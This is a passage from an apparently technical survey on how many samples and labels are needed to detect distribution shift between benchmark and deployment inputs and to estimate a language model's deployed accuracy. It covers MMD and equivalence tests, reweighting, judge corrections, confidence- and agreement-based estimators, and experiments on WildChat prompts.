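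An experiment in *Bellman Contraction under MMD* shows an extreme case. Two distributions occupy alternate corners of a cube, like the black and white squares of a chessboard, so they share no corners but have the same mean. By dimension 16, where each distribution covers 32,768 corners, none of the kernels tested could detect the difference with 100 points per sample.

Real data may be simpler than their number of coordinates suggests. Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that if the data lie on or near a smooth surface with d dimensions, the power depends on d, however many coordinates describe each point. If the distributions are smooth enough, the required sample size is proportional to

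Δ^−(2 + d/4),

where Δ is a measure of the squared difference between them. Halving Δ multiplies the required sample by 8 if d is 4 and by 128 if d is 20. In their experiments, the test kept its power when they increased the resolution of images that varied in only a few ways.

A tester can also restrict the test to the directions in which the data vary most. *Kernel Two-Sample Testing via Directional Components Analysis* (2025) finds that this can greatly increase power if the difference lies in those directions, but leaves almost no power if it lies elsewhere.

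The length of an embedding therefore doesn't determine how many prompts a tester needs. A tester can check more directly whether a sample is large enough by replacing, say, 10% of its prompts with prompts of another kind, running the test against an unaltered sample, and repeating this many times to see how often the test detects the change. This measures the test's power only for that kind of change.

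### Testing whether the inputs are close enough

With 155 held-out inputs, the classifier test would miss a rise in the share of writing tasks from 50% to 54% about 87% of the time, so failing to detect a shift is poor evidence that the benchmark and deployment inputs are alike. To get better evidence, the tester has to make the null hypothesis that the inputs differ.

In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least a chosen margin, θ. Rejecting it is evidence that they differ by less than θ. The 5% limit now applies to the risk of wrongly declaring them equivalent. Drug researchers first used such tests to check whether cheaper drugs work about as well as existing ones.

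Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, develop equivalence tests for whole distributions. The more cautious of their two tests for comparing two samples works as follows:

1. Choose θ, the smallest MMD that would matter.
2. Compute the MMD between the two samples (the square root of MMD²).
3. Redraw each sample from itself with replacement, compute the MMD between each redrawn sample and its original, and add the two values. Repeat this many times and let η be the 95th percentile of the sums.
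4. Declare the distributions equivalent if the MMD from step 2 plus η is less than θ.

The test relies on the triangle inequality. The true MMD cannot exceed the measured MMD plus the distance from each sample to the distribution it came from. η is an estimate of how large the sum of those two distances could be.

Liu and Gandy's other test uses a normal approximation. It has more power, but it found equivalence too often when the margin was small. In one experiment, they compared images of the handwritten digit 1 with mixtures of 1s and 3s. The normal test falsely found equivalence too often, while the cautious test kept such errors within its 5% limit and still found equivalence when the samples were alike.

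### From a margin on inputs to a margin on the score

Passing the test means little if the margin, θ, is too wide. Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the smallest θ that gives the test a stated power, such as 80%, when the distributions are identical. This makes the test usable, but it ties the margin to the sample size. With a hundredth of the data, sampling error is about ten times as large, and so is the margin. A tester with very little data could therefore declare two very different sets of inputs equivalent. Someone who relies on a benchmark score needs a margin based on how much the score could change.

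The definition of MMD offers one way to set it. MMD is the largest difference between the averages of any function under the two distributions, among functions whose norm is at most 1. The norm is a number that the kernel assigns to a function, and it tends to be large if the function changes sharply between inputs that the kernel treats as similar. The pass rate a(x) is also a function of the input. If it is the same in evaluation and deployment, and R is its norm, then

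|S_Q − S_P| ≤ R · MMD.

A tester who can tolerate a change of five points would therefore set θ = 0.05/R.

In the coding-and-writing example, the kernel is 1 for two requests of the same kind and 0 otherwise. Subtracting a constant from the pass rate doesn't affect the difference between two averages, so the tester can subtract 80% and work with +0.1 for coding and −0.1 for writing. The norm of this function is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141. Deployment B has an MMD of √0.18 = 0.424, so the limit is 0.141 × 0.424 = 0.06, or six points, which is exactly how far its score fell. For a tolerance of five points, θ is 0.354, which corresponds to a writing share of 75%.

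The sample size determines how much of this margin is left after subtracting η, the allowance for sampling error. With 1,000 inputs in each sample, η is about 0.07, and the tester can declare equivalence if the two samples' writing shares differ by less than 20 percentage points. With 100 in each, η is about 0.22, and the shares must be within about 9 points. With 40 in each, η takes up the whole margin, so the tester could not declare equivalence even if the two samples were identical.

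For a language model, R is unknown. The tester could estimate it from graded benchmark answers. But if small changes in wording often turn a correct answer into an incorrect one, R may be so large that the required margin is too small to use.

A cruder limit on the change in score can be calculated without R. If the best possible classifier can tell whether an input came from the benchmark or from deployment with accuracy t, and pass rates have not changed, the score can differ by at most 2t − 1. An accuracy of 52% would limit the change to four percentage points. But the tester only knows the accuracy of one classifier, and a better one might be more accurate, which would raise the limit.

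Both limits assume conditional invariance, so neither holds in deployment C.

### The cost of allowing small differences

Computer scientists have studied how much data it takes to distinguish distributions that are close from distributions that are far apart, a problem they call tolerant testing. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) consider inputs that fall into c categories and measure the distance between two distributions by summing the absolute differences in the categories' shares. For deployment B this distance is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

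The table gives their rates for a million categories, leaving out constants and the effect of the distance ε. The first column of figures applies when the tester knows the exact share of every category in one distribution, for example because a benchmark's complete list of questions defines that distribution. The second applies when the tester has only a sample from each.

| What the test must distinguish | One distribution known | Both sampled |
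|---|---|---|
| Identical, or at least ε apart | √c = 1,000 | c^(2/3) = 10,000 |
| At most ε/2 apart, or at least ε apart | c / ln c ≈ 72,000 | c / ln c ≈ 72,000 |

These figures show how the required sample size grows with the number of categories, and are not recommendations. Halving ε multiplies the 1,000 and both 72,000 figures by four, and the 10,000 figure by about 2.5.

A tolerant test needs more examples than a test of exact identity because it has to estimate the total difference, not just detect one. Much of that total may be spread over categories that appear once or never in the sample. With a million categories, Canonne and colleagues' results allow a tolerance of only about 0.001 without requiring more examples, ignoring constant factors.

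Some properties, such as whether all categories are equally common, do not depend on which category is which. For these properties, Chakraborty, Fischer and colleagues (2021) prove in *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* that tolerance at most squares the required sample size, apart from logarithmic factors. The increase from √c to c / ln c is close to that limit.

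The choice of statistic also affects how much harmless deviation a test can tolerate. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) studies many noisy measurements whose true values should all be close to zero. A test can add up either the squares of the measurements or their absolute values. If the null hypothesis is that every true value is exactly zero, both tests detect a given total deviation at the best possible rate. But with 10,000 measurements, the absolute-value test can tolerate a harmless deviation about ten times as large as the squares test can without losing that sensitivity, again ignoring constants.

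A tester needs far fewer examples if they group inputs into perhaps 20 categories instead of a million, but the test will then miss any shift within a category.

### What remains of a benchmark after reweighting

The loss of precision from reweighting can be much greater than in deployment B, where 1,000 benchmark answers count as 735. Suppose that ten of a benchmark's 1,000 items, or 1%, represent a kind of request that makes up half of the traffic. Each of the ten has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each of the other 990 has a weight of 0.5/0.99 = 0.505. The effective sample size is

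(Σg)² / Σg² = 1,000² / (10 × 50² + 990 × 0.505²) ≈ 40.

The reweighted score is about as precise as one based on 40 ordinary items. The tester can calculate this effective sample size from the weights alone, before grading anything. If the score is near 80%, its standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) is 6.3 points instead of 1.3.

The formula is an approximation because it ignores the relationship between weights and outcomes. In the example, the standard error is 7.9 points if the model passes about half of the ten heavily weighted items and 90% of the rest. It is 3.5 points if the model passes about 95% of the heavily weighted items and still 90% of the rest. Pournaderi constructed three shifts with the same effective sample size and measured how much the coverage of weighted prediction intervals varied. The variance matched the formula's prediction in one case, was 12%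 above it in another and was 27% below it in the third.

Reweighting can become impractical when many features shift at once. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that accurate reweighting generally requires a sample of about e^D, where D is the KL divergence of the target distribution from the sampled one. The divergences of independent features add, so the required sample sizes multiply. If 50 such features each contribute 0.2, D is 10 and the required sample is about 22,000 examples. With 100 features, D is 20 and the required sample is about 485 million.

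Using fewer features makes the weights less extreme. *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2020) therefore recommends selecting features before weighting. But if the tester drops a feature that affects whether answers are correct, conditional invariance may fail. In the example above, a safer remedy is to grade a few hundred more items of the kind that has only ten.

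### Grading a sample of deployment outputs

If the tester instead grades a random sample of deployment outputs, the number of labels needed depends mainly on how large a drop in score the tester wants to detect. For a benchmark score of 90% with negligible sampling error, the requirements are as follows.

| Deployment accuracy | Labels needed to detect the fall from 90% |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
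| 88% | 1,500 |
| 89% | 5,700 |

If the 90% comes from a benchmark of 1,000 items, its sampling error raises the number of examples needed from 250 to about 350. None of these figures depends on the number of coordinates in an embedding, the number of categories or how accurately a density ratio is estimated.

Labels can also show that the score is close enough. If deployment accuracy is really 90%, about 280 labels are enough to reject the null hypothesis that it is 85% or lower. This is a one-sided equivalence test, and its margin is already in points of accuracy.

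The number of examples needed rises quickly as the true rate approaches the margin. *KinyaMed* (2026) plans an evaluation of a classifier that must recognize at least 91% of critical cases. By its calculations, with a stricter, two-sided 95% interval, the evaluation needs 145 critical cases if the true rate is 97%, 365 if it is 95% and 1,535 if it is 93%.

An input test can still detect some shifts with fewer examples than a test on grades. In the first table of this section, 155 held-out inputs are enough to detect the change of mix that lowers the score from 80% to 76%, while detecting that drop from grades takes about 650 labels. The input test needs fewer examples because a 20-point change in the mix changes the score by only four points. However, the input test doesn't show how far the score has fallen.

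### Messages that are not independent

These calculations assume that the examples are independent. Twenty messages from one user often concern the same task, so the model may pass or fail most of them together. If 50 users send 20 messages each and the correlation between grades for the same user is 0.2, the variance of the average is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be for independent messages. The 1,000 messages then give an average about as precise as 210 independent messages would. To match 250 independent labels, the tester would need to label about 1,200 messages at 20 per user.

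Benchmarks have the same problem when several questions share a source. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for correlations between questions in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 1.34 points, compared with 0.44 when Miller treated the questions as independent. The questions therefore provided about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can calculate clustered errors and the number of items needed to detect a given gap.

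Generating more data from the same material has limited value. *KinyaMed* warns that its rows come from a small set of seed phrases, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of seeds than to the number of rows. Grading several answers to the same prompt also helps less than grading answers to new prompts. In one of Miller's examples, where pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, grading two answers per prompt instead of one reduces the variance by a third. Grading one answer to each of twice as many prompts would halve it.

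### Rare failures

When failures are rare, a sample may contain none. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a tester who finds no failures can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. For example, if a tester grades 1,000 answers and finds none harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.3%. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 answers is harmful, the tester would need to grade about 30,000 answers and find none harmful.

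A plan that relies on finding no failures can easily go wrong. Testing 300 cases with no failures is enough to show that the failure rate is below 1%, but if the true rate is 0.2%, there is a 45% chance that at least one case will fail. *KinyaMed*, which allows for this risk and uses a stricter interval, calls for 720 cases to show that a classifier labels fewer than 1% of critical cases as routine.

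The 3/n rule also assumes that the cases represent the traffic. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers on the 1,000-item benchmark described above, in which ten items represent half of the traffic. The unweighted 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful answers is 0.3%. But for the half of the traffic represented by only ten items, the limit is 26% (the exact formula gives slightly less than 3/10), so harmful answers to those requests alone could be as much as 13% of all answers.

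## Experiments in estimating performance with few or no labels

Grading a random sample of deployment answers gives a direct estimate of the score, but it takes many labels. Researchers have tried to use fewer labels, or none, by adding evidence that is easier to collect, such as an automatic grader's verdicts, the model's confidence or its agreement with other models. Methods that use fewer labels depend more on assumptions about that evidence.

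### Tracking the error rate with labels

In 2021, Podkopaev and Ramdas proposed a way to monitor a model's error rate for as long as the model is in use. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, describe how it works:

1. Use the graded evaluation answers to compute an upper limit on the evaluation error rate.
2. Grade deployment answers as they arrive, and keep updating a lower limit on the average error rate since monitoring began.
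3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a stated tolerance.

The lower limit comes from a confidence sequence, a series of error margins that are all correct at once with a stated probability, so the tester can check after every label without accumulating false alarms. If the upper limit has at most a 5% chance of being wrong and the lower limit at most a 5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 10%. This bound holds for any kind of shift, as long as the examples are independent. The method tests only average performance, so it should not raise an alarm on deployment D, where a larger share of coding requests offsets worse performance on them.

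The guarantee makes the method cautious. Suppose a model gets 20% of a 1,000-question benchmark wrong and the tolerance is five points. Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper limit on the benchmark error rate at 23.9%, so an alarm requires the lower limit on the deployment error rate to exceed 28.9%. In deployment C, where the error rate is 30%, even a single test at a planned time would need about 4,500 labels for an even chance of an alarm, and a confidence sequence needs more. With 10,000 benchmark questions, the upper limit falls to 21.2%, and the single test would need only about 400 deployment labels.

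The method also reacts slowly to late changes, because it averages over the whole period. If the error rate is 20% for the first 1,000 examples and 30% afterwards, the average doesn't reach 25% until another 1,000 examples have arrived.

### Correcting machine grades with a few labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, add machine grades to this method. An automatic grader marks a large amount of traffic, people grade a small random sample of the same traffic, and the sample shows how far off the automatic grader is on average. The estimate is

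machine error rate on the unlabelled answers + (true error rate − machine error rate) on the labelled answers.

Suppose a language model grades 10,000 deployment answers and marks 16% of them wrong. People grade another 200 and find 48 wrong (24%), while the language model marks only 30 of those 200 wrong (15%). It underestimates the error rate by nine points on these answers, so the corrected estimate is 16% + 9% = 25%.

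The 200 labels alone would give an estimated error rate of 24%, with a standard error of 3.0 points. If the machine grader flagged 28 of the 48 wrong answers and two correct ones, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 2.3 points, about the same as from 350 labels alone.

The corrected estimate is right on average no matter how bad the machine grader is, provided the labelled answers are a random sample of the same traffic. A bad grader makes the estimate less precise, so Zhang and colleagues limit its effect by multiplying both machine error rates by a weight, which they estimate from earlier data. In the example, the best weight is about 0.8, and the estimate becomes 0.8 × 16% + 24% − 0.8 × 15% = 24.8%. With a useless grader, the weight would be near zero, and the estimate would be close to the error rate on the labelled answers alone.

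Zhang and colleagues then apply Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to the corrected estimates. In their experiments, they monitored a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, on questions from five benchmarks, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled examples arriving at each step. From step 200, they added questions that a larger model had failed. For the machine grade, they checked whether the small model's answer matched a second model's.

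The average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. With labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. With machine grades, it came between steps 450 and 509 on average, depending on the grading model. GPT-4.1 gave the earliest alarm, shortening the delay from about 250 steps to 170. In an image experiment with gradually increasing noise, the error rate passed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at about step 760 instead of 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm.

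The researchers measured these delays at a lenient default setting, which allowed up to a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm. A stricter limit would lengthen the delay for every method.

### Reusing old labels with an automatic judge

A team may correct this month's machine grades with human labels from the benchmark or an earlier month. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of correction method then matters, because the share of correct answers may have changed since people assigned those labels.

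They describe a language-model judge by two numbers: its sensitivity, q₁, which is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, which is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If the true accuracy is θ, the judge accepts a share

p = q₁ · θ + (1 − q₀) · (1 − θ).

Solving this for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

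Suppose the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones. On the coding-and-writing benchmark, where 80% of answers are correct, it accepts 78%. In deployment C, where 70% are correct, it accepts 72%. The table shows what each method would estimate for C using labels from the benchmark.

| Method | What has to stay the same | Estimate for C (truth: 70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the benchmark score | Share of correct answers | 80% |
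| Use the judge's score uncorrected | Nothing, but the judge's two kinds of error must cancel out | 72% |
| Add the average gap between people and judge | That average gap | 74% |
| Count how often accepted and rejected answers were really correct | Those two shares | 76.6% |
| Use sensitivity and specificity | The judge's acceptance rates for correct and for incorrect answers | 70% |

Zhang and colleagues also use the third method, but they label new examples at every step, so their correction adjusts as the traffic changes. The method fails here only because the labels are old.

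The average gap changes because the judge marks some correct answers as incorrect and some incorrect answers as correct. When more of the answers are incorrect, it makes more of the second kind of mistake. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the deployment accuracy at 50% and varied the accuracy in the labelled data from 25% to 75%. Of the methods in the table, only the one based on sensitivity and specificity remained unbiased throughout.

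That method requires the judge to accept correct answers at the same rate in deployment as on the benchmark, and likewise for incorrect answers. Using the same judge and instructions does not guarantee this, because its verdicts may also depend on length or style. If the new errors in deployment C are more persuasive and the judge accepts 50% of incorrect answers instead of 30%, it will accept 78% of all answers, just as on the benchmark. The corrected estimate is then 80%, which does not show the ten-point loss.

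The correction also loses precision when the judge is weak. Lee and colleagues worked out when it is better to use a fixed number of human grades to check the judge than to estimate the model's accuracy directly. Their formula assumes that machine grading is free and unlimited. If the judge is equally good at recognizing correct and incorrect answers, checking it is worthwhile only if it is right at least 85% of the time when the model's true accuracy is 50%, or about 89% of the time when the true accuracy is 80%.

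They tried the method on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. They treated the votes as the truth, used a tenth of them as labels and estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction removed most of the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide on average. None of the seven judges they assessed on this task was accurate enough to beat using the human votes directly, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

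### Estimates from the model's confidence

Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, estimates deployment accuracy using graded benchmark answers but no deployment labels. The tester chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of benchmark answers below it equals the model's benchmark error rate. If a model gets 20% of a benchmark wrong and 20% of its benchmark answers have a confidence below 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If 26% of its deployment answers then fall below 0.62, the estimated accuracy is 74%.

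The threshold can misclassify individual answers, as long as there are as many incorrect answers above it as correct answers below it. The method assumes that this balance also holds in deployment. Suppose 10% of coding answers and 30% of writing answers fall below the threshold, matching the error rate for each task on the coding-and-writing benchmark. The estimate for deployment B is then 74%, which is correct. If the shares are instead 15% and 25%, they still average 20% on the benchmark, but the estimate for B is 77%.

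Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text classifiers, with shifts that included added noise, newly collected versions of old test sets and new subgroups. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their main finding is that the threshold set on evaluation data often works in deployment, although they note that the right threshold would in principle differ for each deployment.

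A language model that writes free text has no single confidence value, but it does assign probabilities to possible next tokens (words or parts of words) at every step. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026), in *Entropy Sentinel*, use these probabilities to estimate how well a model does in each domain:

1. At each step, compute the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, which is higher when the model spreads its probability more evenly.
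2. Summarize the entropies of the whole answer in up to 17 numbers, such as their average, maximum and spread.
3. Train a small classifier on graded answers to predict from these numbers whether an answer is correct.
4. Average the predictions over all the answers in a new domain.

The experiments covered ten mathematics and science benchmarks and nine open models of 3 to 20 billion parameters. In one setting, a classifier trained on an easy benchmark, GSM8K, and a hard one, OlympiadBench, was used to estimate accuracy on the other eight.

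They also tried it on WildBench, a collection of real user prompts in 11 categories. These tasks have no answer key, so another language model, GPT-5.4-Mini, scored the answers from 1 to 10. They trained on ten categories and predicted the average score for the remaining one. The table shows both sets of results.

| Model | Average error, maths and science | Correlation, maths and science | Correlation, user prompts |
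|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | 3 points | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 points | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8 points | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9 points | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 15 points | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13 points | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 8 points | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 4B | 8 points | 0.93 | 0.22 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 7 points | 0.98 | −0.22 |

On mathematics and science, the estimates ranked the benchmarks well for most models. GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 8B had the largest errors. A typical error of seven to nine points is larger than the whole loss in deployment B, so the method is better for finding a model's weakest domains than for checking whether a score has fallen by five points.

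On user prompts, the estimates clearly tracked the judge for only four of the nine models. For the other five, the 95% intervals for the correlation included zero. Good results in mathematics did not predict good results on user prompts. For Ministral 3 3B, the correlation was 0.98 in mathematics and −0.22 on user prompts. The useful features also changed. Total entropy over an answer was among the best signals in mathematics, but for Phi-3.5-Mini it was nearly useless on user prompts, where average entropy worked better. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro don't know why the models differ, and recommend checking the method on each model and type of traffic before relying on it.

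The correlations on user prompts are also weaker evidence about scores than they appear. Each is based on 11 categories, so even the successful ones are imprecise. For example, the interval for Gemma 3 4B runs from 0.37 to 0.94. The researchers subtracted an average from each prediction before comparing it with the judge's scores, so the comparison tests whether the method can rank categories but not whether it gets the level right. The judge's scores may be wrong too. Its instructions are known to favour long answers, although length alone predicted its scores much less well than entropy did for three of the four successful models. For Llama 3.1 8B the gap was smaller, with a correlation of 0.75 for length and 0.89 for entropy.

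The choice of graded examples mattered more than the choice of classifier. The median error was 20 to 27 points with one training benchmark, depending on the model, and 6 to 16 points with four. A mix of easy and hard questions worked best because the classifier has to be trained on both successes and failures. The researchers also applied Garg and colleagues' simple threshold to one entropy feature at a time. Across all training sets, the best version had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the more flexible classifier.

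### Estimates from agreement between models

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement between models often changes along with their accuracy when the inputs shift. Agreement does not prove that either of two models is right, because both can give the same wrong answer.

Earlier researchers had plotted many image classifiers' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data and found that the points often fall close to a straight line. Finding that line requires labels from the shifted data. Baek and colleagues instead plotted agreement, or how often two models give the same answer, which a tester can measure without labels. When the accuracies fell on a line, the agreement rates fell on nearly the same line. A tester can therefore fit a line to the agreement rates and use it to estimate a model's accuracy on shifted data from its known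 accuracy on familiar data.

The lines are straight on a scale that replaces each percentage with the matching point on a standard normal curve. On this scale, the agreement line for CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set for the CIFAR-10 image task, has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 95% accuracy on the original test set, this line predicts 88.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, while the line fitted to the real accuracies predicts 87.9%.

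Baek and colleagues examined more than 20 shifts and hundreds of neural networks. Where the pattern held, their estimates were off by two percentage points or less on average. The pattern did not hold on wildlife photographs from new camera locations or on images of cancer tissue from different hospitals. On the tissue images, a straight line explained only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement.

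If the agreements are scattered, the tester can tell without labels that the estimate is unreliable. But a straight line for agreement does not guarantee the same line for accuracy. Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks, and could not fully explain them. For other classifiers, such as random forests, the agreements sometimes formed a line with a different slope from the accuracy line.

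In 2024, Saxena and colleagues extended the method to foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro consider the method too expensive for continuous monitoring because it requires running several models on the traffic.

### Alarms without labels

Some methods use disagreement to raise an alarm instead of estimating a score. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents one called D3M. The weights in the final layer of its classifier are drawn from a distribution learned from the training data. Each draw gives a slightly different classifier that is also plausible given that data. For a batch of inputs, D3M draws many of these classifiers, measures how often each disagrees with the main model and records the highest rate. It raises an alarm if the rate for a deployment batch is in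 the top 10% of rates for batches of familiar data.

The idea is that plausible classifiers disagree most on inputs that the training data cover poorly, where the model is also more likely to be wrong. The table shows how often D3M and three other methods detected shifts that had reduced accuracy. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that trains new classifiers on each deployment batch and needs the original training data.

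| Method | Heart disease, 50 examples | CIFAR-10.1, 50 examples | Tissue images, 10 examples | Tissue images, 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 97% | 96% |
| Classifier test on inputs | 98% | 4% | 11% | 59% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 27% | 5% | 42% | 69% |

On CIFAR-10.1, the two tests that compare inputs almost never detected the shift, while both disagreement methods usually raised an alarm. On the heart-disease data, the classifier test performed best, and D3M's detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 points between runs.

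Nguyen and colleagues also applied D3M to a model that uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later half-year periods. Its accuracy barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms. When they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients, accuracy fell and D3M detected the change. Their proof that disagreement reveals a loss of accuracy assumes that the correct outcome for each input stays the same, so it does not cover concept shift.

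Amoukou and colleagues replace the labels in Podkopaev and Ramdas's method with a second model's predictions of the first model's error on each input. These predictions can be poor, so the researchers use the labelled evaluation data to choose a cut-off above which most examples actually have large errors. They then track the share of deployment examples with predicted errors above the cut-off, rather than the average predicted error.

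The second model flags some examples on which the first model does well, and the false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of such examples does not rise in deployment. When Amoukou and colleagues checked this assumption with labels, it held in only about half of their cases. In the other half, the share usually rose by less than one percentage point, and they argue that such small violations have little effect.

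The researchers compared the cut-off method with a simpler version that averages the predicted errors. Across thousands of simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, the cut-off method detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler version detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These results aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers counted a shift as harmful for each method if that method raised an alarm when given the true errors. Of the 7,273 shifts, 2,971 were therefore harmful for the cut-off method and 1,218 for the simpler one.

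A test on US census data better indicates performance under natural shifts. The researchers trained an income model for each state on 2014 data and applied it to the other states and Puerto Rico over five years. The cut-off method detected 48% of the cases in which the error rate had risen, while the simpler version detected 1%. About 2% of the cut-off method's alarms were false.

They also ran Detectron on health-survey data. In 1,700 runs with 100 unshifted examples, it raised 1,126 alarms. With larger samples that contained shifts, it detected 96% to 98% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. The cut-off method detected 40% to 74% of the harmful shifts, with 2% to 4% false alarms.

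### Whether these methods escape the identification result

All the methods without labels have produced some accurate results, but each relies on its own assumption, because deployment accuracy cannot be identified from unlabelled data alone. If the pass rate on writing falls in deployment C only because users judge answers more strictly than the benchmark's graders did, none of the signals these methods use will change, so they cannot detect the ten-point loss.

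*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* contains an experiment in which the right assumption depends on the cause of the shift. A model predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service, partly from how much they listen. In one scenario, listeners became less active. In another, a database fault recorded zero activity for half of the users, whose real behaviour had not changed. The recorded inputs shifted similarly in both scenarios.

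The researchers compared two estimators. Reweighting assumes that people with the same recorded activity are as likely to leave as before. Optimal transport matches each new record with an old one and assumes that the recorded features have changed but the outcomes have not. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, a measure of a classifier's accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

| Cause of the shift | Assume no change in score | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
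|---|---|---|---|
| Less active listeners | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each estimator worked when its assumption was right. When its assumption was wrong, or when both causes were present, it did worse than reusing the old score.

A tester can check these assumptions by labelling some deployment answers. If average thresholded confidence gives an accuracy of 74%, about 74% of a random sample of those answers should be correct. A sample of 200 labels would usually reveal an estimate eight points too high. To check whether a judge's sensitivity and specificity have changed, the tester can grade some of the answers it accepted and some it rejected. However, a check covers only the kind of traffic in the sample. Someone who had checked Entropy Sentinel on Ministral 3 3B with mathematics questions would have been wrong to trust it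 on user prompts.

A team with a random sample of labels can also drop the assumption and use the label-free signal as the machine grade in Zhang and colleagues' correction. Zhang and colleagues did this in a second version of their image experiment, replacing another model's answers with the monitored model's confidence. The alarm came at about step 760, compared with 790 for labels alone, and the false-alarm guarantee did not depend on whether the confidence was accurate.

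## Experiments with language-model prompts

Much of the evidence on shift tests comes from images and tables, partly because companies rarely publish their users' prompts. One exception is WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations from people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their data. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) uses WildChat and a framework called LENS to study how prompts shift and whether models do worse as a result.

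### Shifts between periods, users and places

Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message and reply from each English conversation, about 479,000 pairs, and divided them separately by time, user group and place. They split the period from April 2023 to May 2024 into 12 parts with equal numbers of prompts. They treated each internet address as one user, and sorted users by how early they appeared and how many prompts they sent per day. For place, they chose nine cities, states and regions, including California, Paris and Tokyo. They then paired training data from one part with test prompts from another, which gave 192 settings: 64 for time, 56 for user groups and 72 for place.

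In each setting, the experiments compared two copies of the same base model. One copy was fine-tuned (trained further) on prompts and replies from an earlier period, another user group or another place. The other, called the oracle, was fine-tuned on data from the same source as the test prompts, excluding the test prompts themselves. Both copies answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better or declared a tie. Fine-tuning three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on each of 27 training sets produced 81 models, not counting the oracles.

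To measure the shift in each setting, they compared 1,000 training prompts with 1,000 test prompts, using four measures:

- MAUVE compares how the two samples' embeddings are spread over clusters. It is close to 1 if the samples are alike and close to 0 if they are very different.
- The Δ-score is the probability that a random test prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is. It is 0.5 if nothing has shifted, and lower if something has.
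- BLEU measures how many words and short phrases the samples share.
- Perplexity measures how improbable the test prompts are under the fine-tuned model.

They also applied the measures to 72 pairs of random samples to see what values to expect without a shift. The table leaves out perplexity. Its values differed little from those for random samples, and for user groups they suggested less shift than random sampling did.

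| Test prompts from | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random sample | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | – | – | – |
| A later period | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| Another user group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Another place | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

The abstract describes these results as "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the average share of comparisons that the models lost to the oracle, not a drop in benchmark score. A judge can prefer one of two correct answers, so a model could lose every comparison and still pass as many tasks as the oracle.

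Two equally good models that tied as often as the models in the time settings would each lose about 41% of their comparisons. That is the right baseline for the loss rate, rather than zero, and the observed 44% is only slightly higher.

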